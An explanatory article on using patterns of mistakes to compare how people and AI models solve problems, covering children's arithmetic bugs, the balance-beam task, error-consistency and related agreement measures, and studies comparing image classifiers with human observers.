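# Using human error patterns to detect non-humanlike problem solving in AI models

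## Why compare mistakes when two systems score the same?

Error-pattern comparison is a method for studying how an artificial intelligence (AI) model solves a problem. Researchers give the model and a group of people the same items, then look beyond the scores at which items each side gets wrong, what wrong answers it gives, and how its performance changes as the items get harder. The method comes from psychology, where it helped researchers work out how schoolchildren and experimental subjects were thinking. AI researchers have applied it mainly to convolutional networks, which recognize images by applying small learned filters across the picture, and to language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word. Chat assistants are language models with further training.

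A test score carries little information about method. If a person and a model each name 90 of 100 pictures correctly, they may have missed the same ten pictures, or the model may have missed ten that the person got right. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) start from this problem in *Beyond accuracy*, a comparison of image classifiers with people. They use "strategy" to mean an algorithm, the procedure by which a system gets from input to answer, and two strategies can give the same answers. They argue that the problem is most pressing when both systems score near the top, because the scores then have hardly any room to differ. But high scores also leave few mistakes to compare, and perfect scores leave none. Experimenters therefore often make the items harder, for instance by reducing photographs to outlines or silhouettes, until both the person and the model fail on some of them.

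### A pupil who never borrows

For example, a pupil learning subtraction might take the smaller digit from the larger in every column, regardless of which is on top. For 67 − 25 she writes 42, which is right. For 52 − 38 she writes 26 (8 less 2, then 5 less 3), but the right answer is 14. Her teacher can learn nothing about her rule from the 42, because a pupil who subtracts correctly would write the same. The 26 is strong evidence of her rule. It also distinguishes her from a classmate who borrows for the units column but forgets to take one from the tens, because he would have written 24.

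On a worksheet where every top digit happens to be the larger one, this pupil scores 100%. Her rule is then a shortcut, meaning a strategy that scores well on the test at hand but fails when an incidental regularity it relies on is removed. *Repair Theory* (Brown and VanLehn, 1980), a study of where such faulty rules come from, describes one that is harder to detect. Some children always borrow from the leftmost digit of the top number, when they should borrow from the digit immediately to the left of the column they are working on. In a two-column problem these are the same digit, so the rule never fails. With three columns it produces 733 − 216 = 427 instead of 517. Brown and VanLehn suggest that a child could pick up the rule by practising borrowing only on two-column problems.

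One answer is rarely enough to identify the rule a child is using. The child's error profile is better evidence. An error profile is the whole pattern of mistakes a person or system makes: which items they fail, which wrong answers they give, and how their failures vary with conditions.

### A shortcut in an image classifier

A well-documented example involves a generation of image classifiers that newer models have replaced. PASCAL VOC was a public contest in which programs had to name the objects in photographs. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the pictures were collected automatically from the photo-sharing site Flickr, many of the horse pictures carried a copyright tag, and neither the organisers nor the contestants noticed for years.

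Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared a deep neural network with a classifier that used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of many small patches of a picture. Both did very well on these photographs. To find out what each relied on, the researchers computed heatmaps, which divide a classifier's output score among the pixels of the picture. On the horse pictures they inspected, the network's heatmap concentrated on the horse and rider, while the Fisher-vector heatmap concentrated on the tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had this tag.

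They checked this by editing pictures. Cutting the tag out of a horse picture greatly weakened the Fisher-vector model's decision and left the network's almost unchanged. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher-vector model's answer from "car" to "horse". But the network also had a fault. For aeroplanes, it relied partly on padding that was added only to make the input square and was mostly plain blue in aeroplane pictures. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) also reported the horse tag in the heatmaps of a different deep network, which had learned to flag horses as anomalies. So the problem came from the photographs at least as much as from the older technique.

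The contest's own test pictures came from the same source, so the shortcut did not hurt the Fisher-vector model there, and comparing its mistakes with people's on those pictures might have shown nothing unusual. On the doctored Ferrari picture, the model made a mistake no person would make, taking a car for a horse because of small print in the corner. An error comparison therefore needs items on which different strategies give different answers.

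### What a wrong answer can identify

The subtraction examples come from a research programme of the 1970s. Brown and Burton (1978), in *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills*, wanted to explain pupils' mistakes, which existing methods only recorded. They borrowed the programmers' word "bug" for a fault in an otherwise sound procedure. They started from an observation in an earlier report by Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977), *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, that pupils are remarkably good at following procedures but often follow the wrong ones.

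Whenever a column added up to ten or more, one boy wrote down the carry digit and dropped the units. His teacher thought for much of a school year that his arithmetic was random. When a word problem called for 2975 + 1828, he answered 3191 instead of 4803. He had set the problem up correctly and applied his usual rule, but the teacher saw only the final answer and concluded that he had trouble with word problems too.

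To diagnose such cases by computer, Brown and Burton broke subtraction down into small steps, added faulty versions of the steps, and ran the faulty procedures to see which reproduced a pupil's answers. Schoenfeld (1982), in *Recent Advances in Mathematics Education*, summarises their results for 1,325 pupils who took a 15-item test. Faulty procedures, or "bugs", accounted for more than 40% of the errors. More than a fifth of the answer sheets matched a single bug in every answer, and about another fifth came close. Among the pupils, 107 had a fault in borrowing from zero and missed all six items that required it. Until then, their only recorded result was a score of 60%, the same as that of any pupil who missed six items for another reason.

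When Brown and VanLehn attribute a bug to a pupil, they predict which problems he will get wrong and which digits he will write. The bug must generate his answers to the entire test. They distinguish bugs from slips, in which a pupil does something he did not intend.

Even so, people can infer the wrong procedure from a set of answers. Brown and colleagues built a game called BUGGY, in which a computer imitates a pupil with a bug and teachers try to identify it. In one session the teachers saw 17 + 5 = 13, and then posed 18 + 6 and 43 + 79. They decided that the "pupil" was adding the carry back into the column it came from, so that 7 + 5 makes 12, and 1 + 2 makes 3. This rule gives 13, 15 and 23 on the three problems, but so does the cruder rule of adding up every digit (1 + 7 + 5 is 13, for example). For 21 + 39, the teachers' rule gives 51 and the cruder rule gives 15, which was the computer's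 answer.

The bug accounts also faced competing explanations and did not account for every child's errors. Young and O'Shea (1981), in *Errors in Children's Subtraction*, modelled the skill as a set of rules and produced errors by omitting a rule or adding one from another arithmetical task. Excluding errors from wrongly remembered number facts, the model accounted for about two-thirds of the errors ten-year-olds made on over 1,500 problems. Young and O'Shea also offered it as a simpler explanation of Brown and Burton's data. Orey and Burton (1992), in *The Trouble With Error Patterns*, noted that diagnostic programs of this kind had failed on roughly half the children they analysed.

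### What the pattern of failures can identify

Many tests allow only two or three possible answers, so a wrong answer carries much less information than a wrong string of digits. In 1976 the developmental psychologist Robert Siegler showed that an experimenter can still learn a lot by choosing the items carefully. In his task, a child sees a balance beam with weights on pegs at various distances from the fulcrum and predicts whether the beam will tip left, tip right, or balance.

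Siegler proposed that children follow one of four rules, which Schapiro and McClelland (2009) describe in *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition*. On Rule I, a child compares only the number of weights. On Rule II, she also considers distance, but only when the weights are equal. On Rule III, she always considers both, and guesses or muddles through when they conflict. On Rule IV, the physically correct rule, she multiplies weight by distance on each side and compares the products, which are the torques. Siegler used six types of item. The table gives an invented example of each and the result each rule would produce.

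| Item type | Example (weights at peg) | Rule I | Rule II | Rule III | Rule IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | 3 at 2, 3 at 2 | right | right | right | right |
| Weight | 4 at 2, 2 at 2 | right | right | right | right |
| Distance | 3 at 4, 3 at 2 | wrong | right | right | right |
| Conflict, heavier side falls | 5 at 2, 2 at 4 | right | right | guess | right |
| Conflict, farther side falls | 3 at 1, 2 at 4 | wrong | wrong | guess | right |
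| Conflict, beam balances | 4 at 1, 2 at 2 | wrong | wrong | guess | right |
| Expected score | | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

If a child on Rule III guesses evenly among the three answers, she gets a third of the conflict items right on average. Her expected score then equals that of a child on Rule II, but the two children fail on different items. On the items in the fourth row, where the heavier side falls, a child who has progressed to Rule III does worse than a beginner.

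Evidence about difficulty can help show whether children really have such rules in their heads. Someone who strictly follows one of the first two rules, or the torque rule, should answer the same way whether the torques differ by a little or a lot. But children are more likely to answer as a more advanced rule would when the difference is large. Some researchers think this holds only for extreme differences, but Schapiro and McClelland see it across the whole range and take it as a sign that children's knowledge is graded. They also built a neural network with no explicit rules, only connections that strengthen and weaken in small steps. It reproduced nearly all the data on the passage from Rule I to Rule II in an experiment with 314 children, though a few of the children changed more abruptly than the network typically did. A pattern of answers that fits a rule may therefore come from a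 system that doesn't contain that rule, and measuring which problems get harder, and by how much, can reveal this when counting failures does not.

### Predicting single trials

David Green argued for this kind of detail in a 1964 paper on how consistently people detect sounds. Researchers in his field, psychophysics (the study of how physical stimuli relate to perception), averaged over many trials and often over many listeners. Green wanted a "molecular" psychophysics in which models predict a person's response to each individual stimulus. Geirhos and colleagues report that he also expected accuracy to stop being a good criterion for comparing models of perception once the models became more advanced.

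Hearing researchers took up the programme. Berg (1992), in *A profile analysis model*, used trial-by-trial analysis to estimate how much weight a listener gives to each component of a complex sound, and how much of the variation in the listener's responses comes from internal noise. In a typical detection experiment, this noise is large enough that a person who goes through the same trials twice gives the same response on only about three out of four. No model can therefore be expected to predict every response.

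### What follows from matching mistakes

Geirhos and colleagues applied Green's idea to comparing people with image classifiers. They measured error consistency, the extent to which two systems fail on the same items more often than their accuracies alone would predict. The convolutional networks of the time agreed with people little more than chance would predict, so they inferred that the networks and the people were very likely using different strategies. This inference depends on their claim that similar errors are a "necessary, but not a sufficient condition" for similar strategies.

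Their illustration of "not sufficient" is a pair of methods for sorting a list. Quicksort picks one entry, divides the others into those that belong before it and those that belong after, and does the same again within each part. Mergesort cuts the list in half, sorts each half, and then interleaves the two. The steps are different and the output is always the same, so nobody could tell the methods apart by comparing outputs, right or wrong. (Running times might do it. A simple version of Quicksort becomes very slow on a list that is already in order, and Mergesort does not, which is again evidence about difficulty.)

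If two systems with the same strategy must make errors on the same items, then two systems whose errors are unrelated have different strategies. Geirhos and colleagues state this without qualification for an error consistency of zero. They are less careful about scores above zero, which they interpret at one point as "similar strategies". Shared errors are necessary for a shared strategy but not sufficient, so a score above zero can't establish that the strategies are similar.

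Both halves of the claim are in dispute. Unrelated mistakes need not mean unrelated strategies, because two pupils using the same procedure can make different slips, and two systems can run the same procedure on inputs of different quality, such as a sharp picture and a blurred one. As for matching mistakes, the teachers playing BUGGY had a rule that fitted every answer they had seen and was still wrong, but they had seen only three answers. A match across hundreds of varied items, down to the particular wrong answers, would be much harder to explain as coincidence, and it is reasonable to ask how far short of proof it would fall. Only results from image and language models can settle how well either inference works in practice, and getting them requires a way of counting shared mistakes that does not give two systems a higher score just because both are accurate.

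## How is the similarity of two sets of mistakes measured?

Suppose systems A and B answer the same 100 items, and each gets 80 right and 20 wrong. If 12 items are wrong for both, each system also misses 8 items that the other gets right. They have the same result on 84 items (both wrong on 12 and both right on 72), so their observed agreement is 0.84.

That sounds high, but most of it comes from accuracy. Two systems that are each right 80% of the time, and have nothing else in common, will both be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of items and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. They will therefore agree on 68% by chance. For accuracies p₁ and p₂, the formula is:

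expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

To get error consistency, Geirhos and colleagues subtract this from the observed agreement, then divide by the largest difference there could have been:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

For A and B, κ is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5, halfway between chance and complete agreement. The table shows how κ changes with the number of shared errors when both systems still score 80.

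| Shared errors | Both right | Observed agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 0.60 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 64 | 0.68 | 0 |
| 12 | 72 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 80 | 1.00 | 1 |

Chance alone would produce four shared errors, because B fails on 20% of all items and would therefore fail on about 20% of the items that A fails on. If A and B share fewer than four errors, κ is negative.

Without the correction, accurate systems look alike even when their mistakes are unrelated. Two independent systems with 95% accuracy agree on 90.5% of items, as Athreya and Malladi (2026) calculate in *More Accurate, Less Human*, a study of how vision models group what is in a picture. Observed agreement would rank this unrelated pair above A and B, who share more than half their mistakes. κ is 0 for the unrelated pair and 0.5 for A and B.

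The psychologist Jacob Cohen published the formula for κ in 1960 to check whether two people sort cases into the same categories. Geirhos and colleagues apply it to whether each answer is right or wrong, not to the answers themselves. Shared correct answers count as much as shared errors. The researchers still call the result "error consistency" because accurate systems make few errors, and the trials where they do are the most informative.

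*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) interprets κ for two equally accurate systems as the share of results that one would have to copy from the other to produce their agreement. If κ = 0.5, for example, B would copy A's result on half the items and answer the rest independently. It would then copy 10 of A's 20 errors and share about 2 more by chance, for a total of 12. This interpretation doesn't hold when the accuracies differ, and κ is undefined when neither system makes a mistake.

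### Which wrong answer?

The pupil who writes 26 for 52 − 38 and the classmate who writes 24 have different faulty rules, but κ counts them as agreeing because both are wrong. In the last row of the table, A and B could give different wrong answers on all 20 items and κ would still be 1.

In *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2024) ask how to compare two equally accurate classifiers if one mistakes bears for cats and the other mistakes them for books. They propose misclassification agreement, which uses only the items that both systems got wrong. It is the share of those items on which the two gave the same wrong answer, corrected for chance with Cohen's formula. The chance level depends on how often each system uses each label.

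For example, suppose the 12 items that A and B both missed are pictures of bears, and each system answered "cat", "dog" and "horse" four times each. If the two sets of answers were unrelated, they would match on a third of the pictures (3 × 1/3 × 1/3). If they match on 8 of the 12, misclassification agreement is (0.67 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.5.

Two systems can have high misclassification agreement without responding alike to individual pictures. If both label every bear they miss as a cat and every truck they miss as a car, their misclassification agreement is 1, but a fixed substitution for each category would be enough to produce that score.

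Xu and colleagues compared the two measures on a large set of distorted photographs that people and many models had classified. Some pairs of systems had a high κ but low misclassification agreement, mostly on heavily distorted photographs, on which both systems did badly. Other pairs had a κ near zero but medium or high misclassification agreement, mostly where accuracy was high, so there may have been few shared errors to count.

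Misclassification agreement also needs labels that mean the same thing from one item to the next. "Cat" does, but "option B" on a multiple-choice test does not. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure for such tests, mainly to compare language models with one another. They call it CAPA, for "chance adjusted probabilistic agreement". It has the same form as κ, but two systems agree on a question only if they choose the same option. To work out the chance level, Goel and colleagues assume that a system that goes wrong is equally likely to choose any of the wrong options. If every question has the same number of options, the formula is:

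expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (number of options − 1)

With four options, the expected agreement for A and B is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.653. If they choose the same wrong option on all 12 shared errors, their observed agreement is 0.84 and CAPA is 0.54. If they choose different wrong options on all 12, they agree only on the 72 questions both got right, so their observed agreement is 0.72 and CAPA is 0.19. κ is 0.5 in both cases. With two options, each question has only one wrong option, so CAPA equals κ.

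The assumption about wrong options matters because test writers often include a wrong option that is meant to be tempting. If most of those who miss the question choose it, CAPA counts their agreement as similarity beyond chance. Misclassification agreement partly avoids this because its chance level is based on how often each system actually gives each answer.

Language models assign a probability to each option, and CAPA can use these in place of a single choice. For each question, one multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds up the products. The sum is the chance that the models would agree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. (In the formula for expected agreement, p₁ and p₂ then stand for the average probability each model gives to the correct option.)

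Goel and colleagues give two examples of why this might be worthwhile. A model that gives two options 49% and 51% hardly differs from one that gives them 51% and 49%, but the two models choose different answers. A model that gives 99% and 1% chooses the same answer as one that gives 51% and 49%, but is far more confident. The sum of products is about 0.50 for the first pair of models and 0.51 for the second, so CAPA no longer treats the first pair as complete disagreement or the second as complete agreement. A drawback is that even identical models score below 1 unless they are certain. If both give 80% and 20%, the sum is only 0.68. A person usually gives one answer and no probabilities, so a comparison with one person has to use the simpler version.

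### Confusion matrices

A confusion matrix is a table of how often a system gives each possible answer for each true category. The row for bears might show that a system saw ten bears and called seven of them bears and three of them cats. Correct answers are on the diagonal, and errors are everywhere else.

A confusion matrix records wrong answers but not which pictures produced them. Suppose that, out of ten pictures, A mistakes bears 1 to 3 for cats, B mistakes bears 4 to 6 for cats, and both get the rest right. Their matrices have identical rows for bears, but they never fail on the same picture, and κ for the ten pictures is −0.43. Geirhos and colleagues criticise comparisons of confusion matrices for pooling over trials in this way. Green's "molecular" psychophysics was an attempt to avoid it.

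Accuracy is a problem here too. Most of an accurate system's answers are on the diagonal, so two accurate systems have similar matrices whatever errors they make. Xu and colleagues therefore remove the diagonal. Their class-level error divergence compares only the errors, in three steps:

1. For each true category, turn each system's counts of wrong answers into proportions. (They first add 0.5 to every count, which keeps a category with very few errors from producing extreme proportions.)
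2. Measure how far apart the two systems' proportions are, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This is the average distance of two probability distributions from the distribution midway between them, and it is zero when they are identical.
3. Multiply each category's result by the number of errors the two systems made on it, and add up the results.

A low total means that the systems make similar substitutions. In the example of the ten bears, the total is zero because both systems mistake bears only for cats. Because the weights are counts, the total also tends to grow with the number of errors, so totals from tests of very different sizes are hard to compare.

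Because the measure needs only two matrices, the systems don't have to see the same pictures. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) used the measure to compare people's errors across different kinds of distortion, such as reduced contrast and added noise. They found that the error pattern depended more on how hard the pictures had become than on the kind of distortion. κ and misclassification agreement could not have shown this because both require answers to the same items.

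### Object-level and image-level patterns

Averaging over pictures also hides which pictures are hard. Rajalingham, Issa and colleagues (2018) measured how much this matters in *Large-Scale, High-Resolution Comparison of the Core Visual Object Recognition Behavior*. They showed people a picture for a tenth of a second and then asked which of two objects had been in it. The two objects came from a set of 24, which gives 276 possible pairs.

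They computed patterns from the answers at two levels of detail. An object-level pattern has one number for each object (24 numbers) or for each pair of objects (276), averaged over all the pictures. An image-level pattern has one number for each picture (240, with ten pictures of each object) or for each combination of a picture and one of the 23 wrong objects (5,520).

Each number is a d′ (pronounced "d prime"), a measure that separates the ability to tell two things apart from a preference for one answer. Someone who says "zebra" whenever in doubt will recognise nearly every zebra, but will also call many dogs zebras. To calculate d′, one converts the rates of correct and false "zebra" answers to positions on the normal curve and subtracts the second from the first. Rates of 84% and 16% give a d′ of about 2. If both rates are 84%, d′ is zero, because the person says "zebra" just as often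 when there is no zebra.

If an object is hard to recognise, most pictures of it will be hard, so an image-level pattern partly repeats the object-level one. To remove this overlap, Rajalingham and colleagues subtracted the object's average from each picture's number. More than half of the variation in people's image-level patterns remained (52% in the shorter version and 58% in the longer), and an object-level comparison misses all of it. The choice of level affected their conclusion, because the convolutional networks they tested resembled people at the object level but not at the image level.

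### Comparing difficulty orderings

Sometimes researchers know only how hard each item is for people, for instance from the share of students who got it right. They can then rank the items from easiest to hardest for people and for a model, and compare the two difficulty orderings. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which is 1 if the orderings are the same, around 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If there are no ties:

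ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. If a model ranks five items in the same order as people do, except that it swaps the second and third, the sum of d² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

Spearman's ρ compares only the order of the items by difficulty. A model that succeeds on the hardest item 90% of the time and on the easiest 99% can have the same order as people whose success rates range from 30% to 95%. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) chose ρ partly for this reason in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*. It also let them use exam questions with numerical difficulty scores alongside questions labelled only easy, medium or hard.

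A model that answers each question once produces only two ranks, right and wrong. Li and colleagues got a finer ordering by treating 21 language models as a class of students and fitting a Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing. It gives each test-taker an ability θ and each item a difficulty β, and sets the probability of a correct answer to:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

When ability equals difficulty, the probability is one half. The estimated β values rank the items for the models as a group, but not for any individual model.

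Correlating the difficulty orderings of models and students works poorly when the models rarely fail. In a set of 667 questions from the United States medical licensing exam, about three quarters were each solved by at least 90% of the models. The correlation between the two orderings was 0.13, which Li and colleagues attribute to the lack of variation in difficulty for the models. The low correlation is therefore weak evidence that different questions are hard for models and for students.

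Researchers can also rank whole tasks. *HUME* (2025) ranked 19 combinations of task and language by people's scores and by language models' scores, and found a correlation of 0.52. So the models tended to do well on the tasks that people did well on, but they could still have failed on different items within each task. With only 19 points, the correlations are also imprecise. For example, one model's correlation of 0.30 was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

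### People as the yardstick

People do not agree perfectly with one another, so a model could behave just like a person and still score well below 1. Researchers therefore compare the model's score with the agreement between people on the same items, called the human-human ceiling. For κ, this is usually the average over all pairs of people. Geirhos and colleagues found an average of 0.33 for cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. A model with a κ of 0.33 on those images would agree with a typical person as much as another person does.

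The ceiling depends on the items. Xu and colleagues (2026) studied distorted photographs, some so degraded that people named them no better than chance. People's errors on these had little in common, so a low score for a model would be very weak evidence that it solves the task differently from people.

Part of the disagreement between people is noise, since the same person may answer differently when a trial is repeated. Rajalingham and colleagues correct for this by splitting the trials at random into two halves and computing the pattern from each half. The correlation between the halves is the pattern's reliability. They then divide the correlation between model and people by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

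corrected correlation = r(model, people) / √(reliability of model × reliability of people)

If the uncorrected correlation is 0.60, people's reliability is 0.81 and the model's is 1, the corrected correlation is 0.60 / √(0.81 × 1) = 0.67. The model is compared with the pooled answers of 1,472 participants, so a model that behaved exactly like them as a group would score 1 on average, even with limited data. An individual would usually score below 1, because individuals differ from the group in ways that are not noise.

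Athreya and Malladi compare models with a group of ten people who had named the objects in a set of silhouettes. They use the share of people who got each silhouette right, instead of calculating κ between a model and each person. If nine of the ten people got a silhouette right, the model's agreement with them on that item is 0.9 if the model is right and 0.1 if it is wrong. The observed agreement is the average over all items, and the rest of the calculation is the same as before.

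For example, suppose the shares of people who get four pictures right are 1.0, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and a model fails only on the last. The observed agreement is (1.0 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.7) / 4 = 0.8. The model's accuracy is 0.75 and people's average accuracy is 0.7, so the expected agreement is 0.6 and κ is 0.5. If the model instead fails only on the first picture, which everyone got right, κ is −0.375. No set of results on these four pictures can give a κ above 0.5, because when people disagree about a picture, a model cannot agree with all of them.

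This version of κ is closely related to a comparison of which items are difficult for the model and for people. If m is 1 when the model is right and 0 when it is wrong, and p is the share of people who are right, the agreement on an item is mp + (1 − m)(1 − p), which equals 1 − m − p + 2mp. Averaging this over the items and subtracting the expected agreement leaves twice the covariance of m and p. So κ is positive when the model tends to succeed on the items that more people get right. For the 45 models in the study, this κ was always within 0.013 of the average of the ten separate κ values.

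The average κ between two people on the silhouettes was 0.489, but individual pairs ranged from 0.15 to 0.81. A group average might be easier to match than one noisy individual, which would make 0.489 too low a ceiling for the models. Athreya and Malladi tested this by scoring each person against the other nine as a group. The average was almost the same, at 0.487, and the most typical person scored 0.616. Because the ceiling is an average, some people exceed it, and a model can too. The highest-scoring models, at 0.54 to 0.59, were about as close to the group as its most typical members.

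### Comparison of the measures

Xu and colleagues advise caution when interpreting κ or misclassification agreement alone, because either can be high when the other is low. The other measures also have limitations.

| Measure | Data needed | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error consistency (κ) | Right or wrong for both systems on the same items | Failures on the same items, beyond chance | Which wrong answers they give |
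| κ with the share of people right | The model's results and the share of people right on each item | Whether the model fails where more people fail | Wrong answers given; differences between individuals |
| Misclassification agreement | Both systems' answers on the same items, with enough shared errors | The same wrong answers, beyond chance | Whether they fail on the same items |
| CAPA | Answers or probabilities on the same multiple-choice questions | The same choices, beyond chance | Whether a shared wrong option was simply tempting |
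| Confusion matrix | Counts of answers for each true category | Which categories a system mixes up | Which items it fails |
| Class-level error divergence | Two confusion matrices; the items may differ | Differences in the wrong answers given for each category | Whether they fail on the same items |
| Object-level pattern | Many answers for each object | Which objects are hard to tell apart | Which pictures of an object are hard |
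| Image-level pattern | Many answers for each picture | Which pictures are hard | Individual responses, if the answers are pooled |
| Rank correlation of difficulty | A graded difficulty for each item or condition | The same order from easy to hard | Wrong answers given; overall accuracy |

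## Do image classifiers fail on the same pictures as people?

Rajalingham and colleagues, who found that neural networks resembled people at the object level but not at the image level, also tested five rhesus monkeys. The monkeys completed more than 800,000 trials on touchscreen tablets in their home cages. Their results suggest roughly how closely a different brain that recognises objects well can match people.

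The researchers made 2,400 pictures by rendering three-dimensional models of 24 objects at random positions, sizes and angles, and pasting each one onto an unrelated background. The unrelated backgrounds prevented a classifier from relying on an object's usual surroundings, as it could in ordinary photographs by recognising deserts to identify camels. The networks had already been trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. The researchers gave each network a new final layer and trained it to name the 24 objects.

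The table gives corrected correlations with the pooled answers of the 1,472 participants. The "other people" are five additional participants, who each did about 53,000 trials. The last two rows leave out differences between objects.

| Pattern | Best network | Monkeys | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confusions between pairs of objects | above 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Difficulty of each picture | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
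| Difficulty of each picture with each wrong object | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

Every convolutional network had a corrected correlation above 0.8 with people on which objects it confused. People, monkeys and networks all tended to mix up camels and dogs, for example. But the monkeys matched people much more closely than even the best network, Inception-v3, on which individual pictures were difficult. The square of a corrected correlation is the share of explainable variation that two patterns have in common. Inception-v3 accounted for about 38% of the explainable variation in how hard people found different pictures of the same object, and the monkeys accounted for about 59%.

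The networks also resembled one another in how they differed from people. The researchers took each network's image-level pattern, removed the part that people's pattern could predict, and compared what was left. Copies of Inception-v3 trained from different random starting values shared 79% of this remainder. Networks with other designs shared 70% with Inception-v3, and copies with extra training on synthetic pictures shared 57%. Changing the training pictures therefore made more difference than changing the design.

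Rajalingham and colleagues could not find the cause of the mismatch. People, monkeys and Inception-v3 all did better when the object was large and near the centre. Object size, position, angle and contrast together explained only about 10% of the networks' departures from people. Giving Inception-v3 a retina-like input, sharp in the middle and coarser towards the edges, did not improve the match, and neither did extra training on 6.9 million synthetic pictures. Training on synthetic pictures alone made it worse. But among networks trained on ImageNet, the more accurate ones matched people's image-level pattern better (correlation 0.97), so one might have expected the gap to close as classifiers improved.

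### Near-chance agreement in 2020

Geirhos and colleagues looked for such a trend on stranger pictures: 1,280 cue-conflict images, 160 edge pictures, which look like line drawings, and 160 silhouettes. They used answers from ten people in a 2019 experiment, who saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. Sixteen convolutional networks trained on ImageNet classified the same pictures. Because these networks choose among 1,000 narrow categories, the researchers averaged the probabilities within each broad category, such as those for all the dog breeds.

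They also tested CORnet-S, a network inspired by the visual areas of the primate brain. It is recurrent, meaning it feeds some of its output back in and processes it again, whereas most image classifiers work in a single pass. CORnet-S had done very well on Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks partly by how well they predict the activity of neurons in primates looking at the same pictures.

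On the cue-conflict images, the human-human ceiling for κ was 0.33. CORnet-S had a κ of 0.066 with people, compared with 0.068 for ResNet-50, a standard network without the brain-inspired design, and 0.080 for AlexNet, a network from 2012. CORnet-S and ResNet-50 had a κ of 0.711 with each other, so the brain-inspired design made little difference to which pictures the network failed on. In all three experiments, networks agreed with one another more than people agreed with one another. The highest κ, 0.793, was between two networks from different families.

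The low κ scores with people are weaker evidence than they seem, because κ cannot be high when two systems differ greatly in accuracy. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂, their observed agreement can be at most 1 − |p₁ − p₂|. On cue-conflict images, where the shape counts as the right answer, people were right about 78% of the time and ResNet-50 only 18%, since networks of this kind mostly go by texture. Even if a typical person had been right on every picture that ResNet-50 got right, their κ would have been only about 0.12. On the edge pictures the accuracies were about 87% and 14%, so the highest possible κ was about 0.05 and a score near zero was almost inevitable. The accuracies alone show that ResNet-50 clearly differed from people on these pictures. The κ of 0.711 between the two networks does not have this problem, because they were equally accurate.

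Silhouettes were a fairer test because people named about 75% of them and the best network 56%, so κ could have reached nearly 0.6. On these pictures, networks that were more accurate on ImageNet agreed more with people, and their ImageNet accuracy accounted for about 25% of the variation in κ. There was no such trend for cue-conflict images or edge pictures. The trend was reversed for ordinary ImageNet photographs, though only two people had classified those.

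Changing the training images had a larger effect. Geirhos and colleagues compared networks trained with different amounts of texture-altered images. The network that relied most on shape had a κ of 0.195 with people on cue-conflict images, almost three times ResNet-50's. Part of the increase probably came from higher accuracy, since a network that names the shape more often also gets more of these images right.

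### What larger training sets changed

A year later, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) ran a much larger comparison in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, testing 52 models and 90 people on 17 sets of pictures. The sets included sketches, photographs in the style of paintings, and pictures with increasing amounts of noise, blur or rotation. The researchers designed them to be out-of-distribution for networks trained on ImageNet, meaning that they differ in kind from the training pictures. They released the pictures, human answers and software as a benchmark called model-vs-human, for testing new models in the same way.

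People again saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that limits how much further the brain can process the picture. This makes the comparison fairer to networks that work in a single pass, but people might have done better with more time.

ImageNet has about 1.3 million training pictures. Some of the newer models were trained on between 14 million and 940 million, which improved accuracy more than any change of design did. Noisy Student, a convolutional network trained on 300 million pictures, averaged 83% across the benchmark, well above human accuracy, while ResNet-50 averaged 56%.

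Agreement with people improved less consistently. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images paired with text, had the highest average κ, at 0.281. ResNet-50 scored 0.208. Noisy Student, the most accurate model in the study, scored only 0.169.

On sketches, silhouettes, edge pictures, cue-conflict images and blurred pictures, where people were still more accurate than the models, a model's accuracy predicted its κ with people almost perfectly. On the other twelve sets, where the best models had overtaken people in accuracy, more accurate models did not agree with people any more than less accurate ones did.

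The limit on κ may explain part of this difference. As a model's accuracy rises, the highest κ it could reach with people increases until it matches their accuracy, then falls. For a person who gets 75% right, the limit is 0.15 with a model at 20%, 1 with a model at 75%, and 0.5 with a model at 90%. A model with a higher limit won't necessarily make the same mistakes as people. But on sketches, some models caught up with people in accuracy, and a few with large training sets also agreed with people more than with standard networks, which Geirhos and colleagues had not seen before.

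They also tried to find out why CLIP did so well. The number of training pictures could not be the whole reason, because Noisy Student was trained on nearly as many. Better labels did not seem to be the reason either, because a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet relabelled with CLIP's answers was no more robust than one trained on the original labels. A version of CLIP built on ResNet-50 did poorly on most of the benchmark, so training on text was not enough. The successful version used a vision transformer, a design that divides a picture into patches and relates them to one another. The combination of this design and text training seemed to matter.

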